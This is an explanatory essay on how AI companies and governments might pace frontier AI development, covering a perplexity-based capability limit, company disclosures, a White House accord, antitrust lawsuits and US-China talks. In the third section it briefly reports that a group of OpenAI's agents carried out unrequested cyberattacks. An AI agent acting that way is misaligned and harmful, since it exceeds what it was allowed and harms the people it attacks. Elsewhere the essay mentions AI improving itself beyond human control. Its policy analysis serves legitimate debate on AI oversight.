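No one knows how capable an AI system has to be before it becomes uncontrollable. In the threshold experiments, groups that were unsure where disaster began usually did too little to avoid it. Negotiators can agree on a clear limit of their own, as they might for climate change.

OpenAI proposed such limits in November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score means better prediction. Constantin (2026), in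 *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures in return, but saw three drawbacks in using this measure as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems. Developers could game it easily. It would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning. The last problem resembles carbon leakage, because progress would move from the stage the limit covers to one it doesn't.

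A usable limit would therefore have to combine several measures, and developers would have to set it well below the level they expect to be dangerous. Even with a good measure, someone would have to decide whether the safeguards for the next step are adequate, and a company that judges its own safeguards has an interest in approving them.

### What companies have agreed to

Support for slowing down spread quickly in 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lists a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, followed in September by Amodei's call for pacing, which Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported. Amodei's two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

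Like governments' promises, these endorsements can't show whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Steps that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, whether or not other companies did the same. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Disclosures like these shorten the time a company can race unseen, but they don't yet bind any company to a particular speed.

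On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Much like the climate convention of 1992, it attracted wide membership without calling for anyone to slow down.

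*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November and outlined a law with speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without human control. Amodei still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### The antitrust objection

The theory of stable treaties began with cartels, and a joint slowdown by AI companies can look like a cartel. Competitors who agree to release fewer or weaker products may be breaking antitrust law, even if their motive is safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* reports that AI companies worry about this and that Anthropic has asked regulators to explain which kinds of cooperation are allowed. Lawfare argued that this legal problem comes before any question of how to design a pause.

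Chatbot subscribers took the objection to court on 18 September 2026. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press (2026) reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. In November the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) published answers from antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of them opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

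The concern about competition is reasonable, because established companies could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high and newcomers out. Companies can start by sharing test results or reporting incidents, which restricts competition much less than a common limit on the pace of development. If governments want such a limit, they should set it by law. Companies would then be following a public rule instead of making a private deal, and a court could enforce it against those that refused.

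### Talks between the United States and China

American law can't slow developers in China. During a state visit in September 2026, the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details, and according to the Chinese account, AI should always remain under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026), no written statement from the talks contains that agreement.

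A hotline is useful in a stag hunt because it makes each side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Governments can't use it to check whether the other side has slowed AI development, and neither has promised to slow down. An agreement on the pace of development would need inspectors inside companies in both countries, a register of chips or some other check that both governments trust.

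The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, since the treaty and its inspections were meant for rivals as well as friends. It also cites a less encouraging precedent, the ban on biological weapons. Talks on verifying that ban collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft text. Biological research is easy to hide, and AI development is only partly easier to observe.
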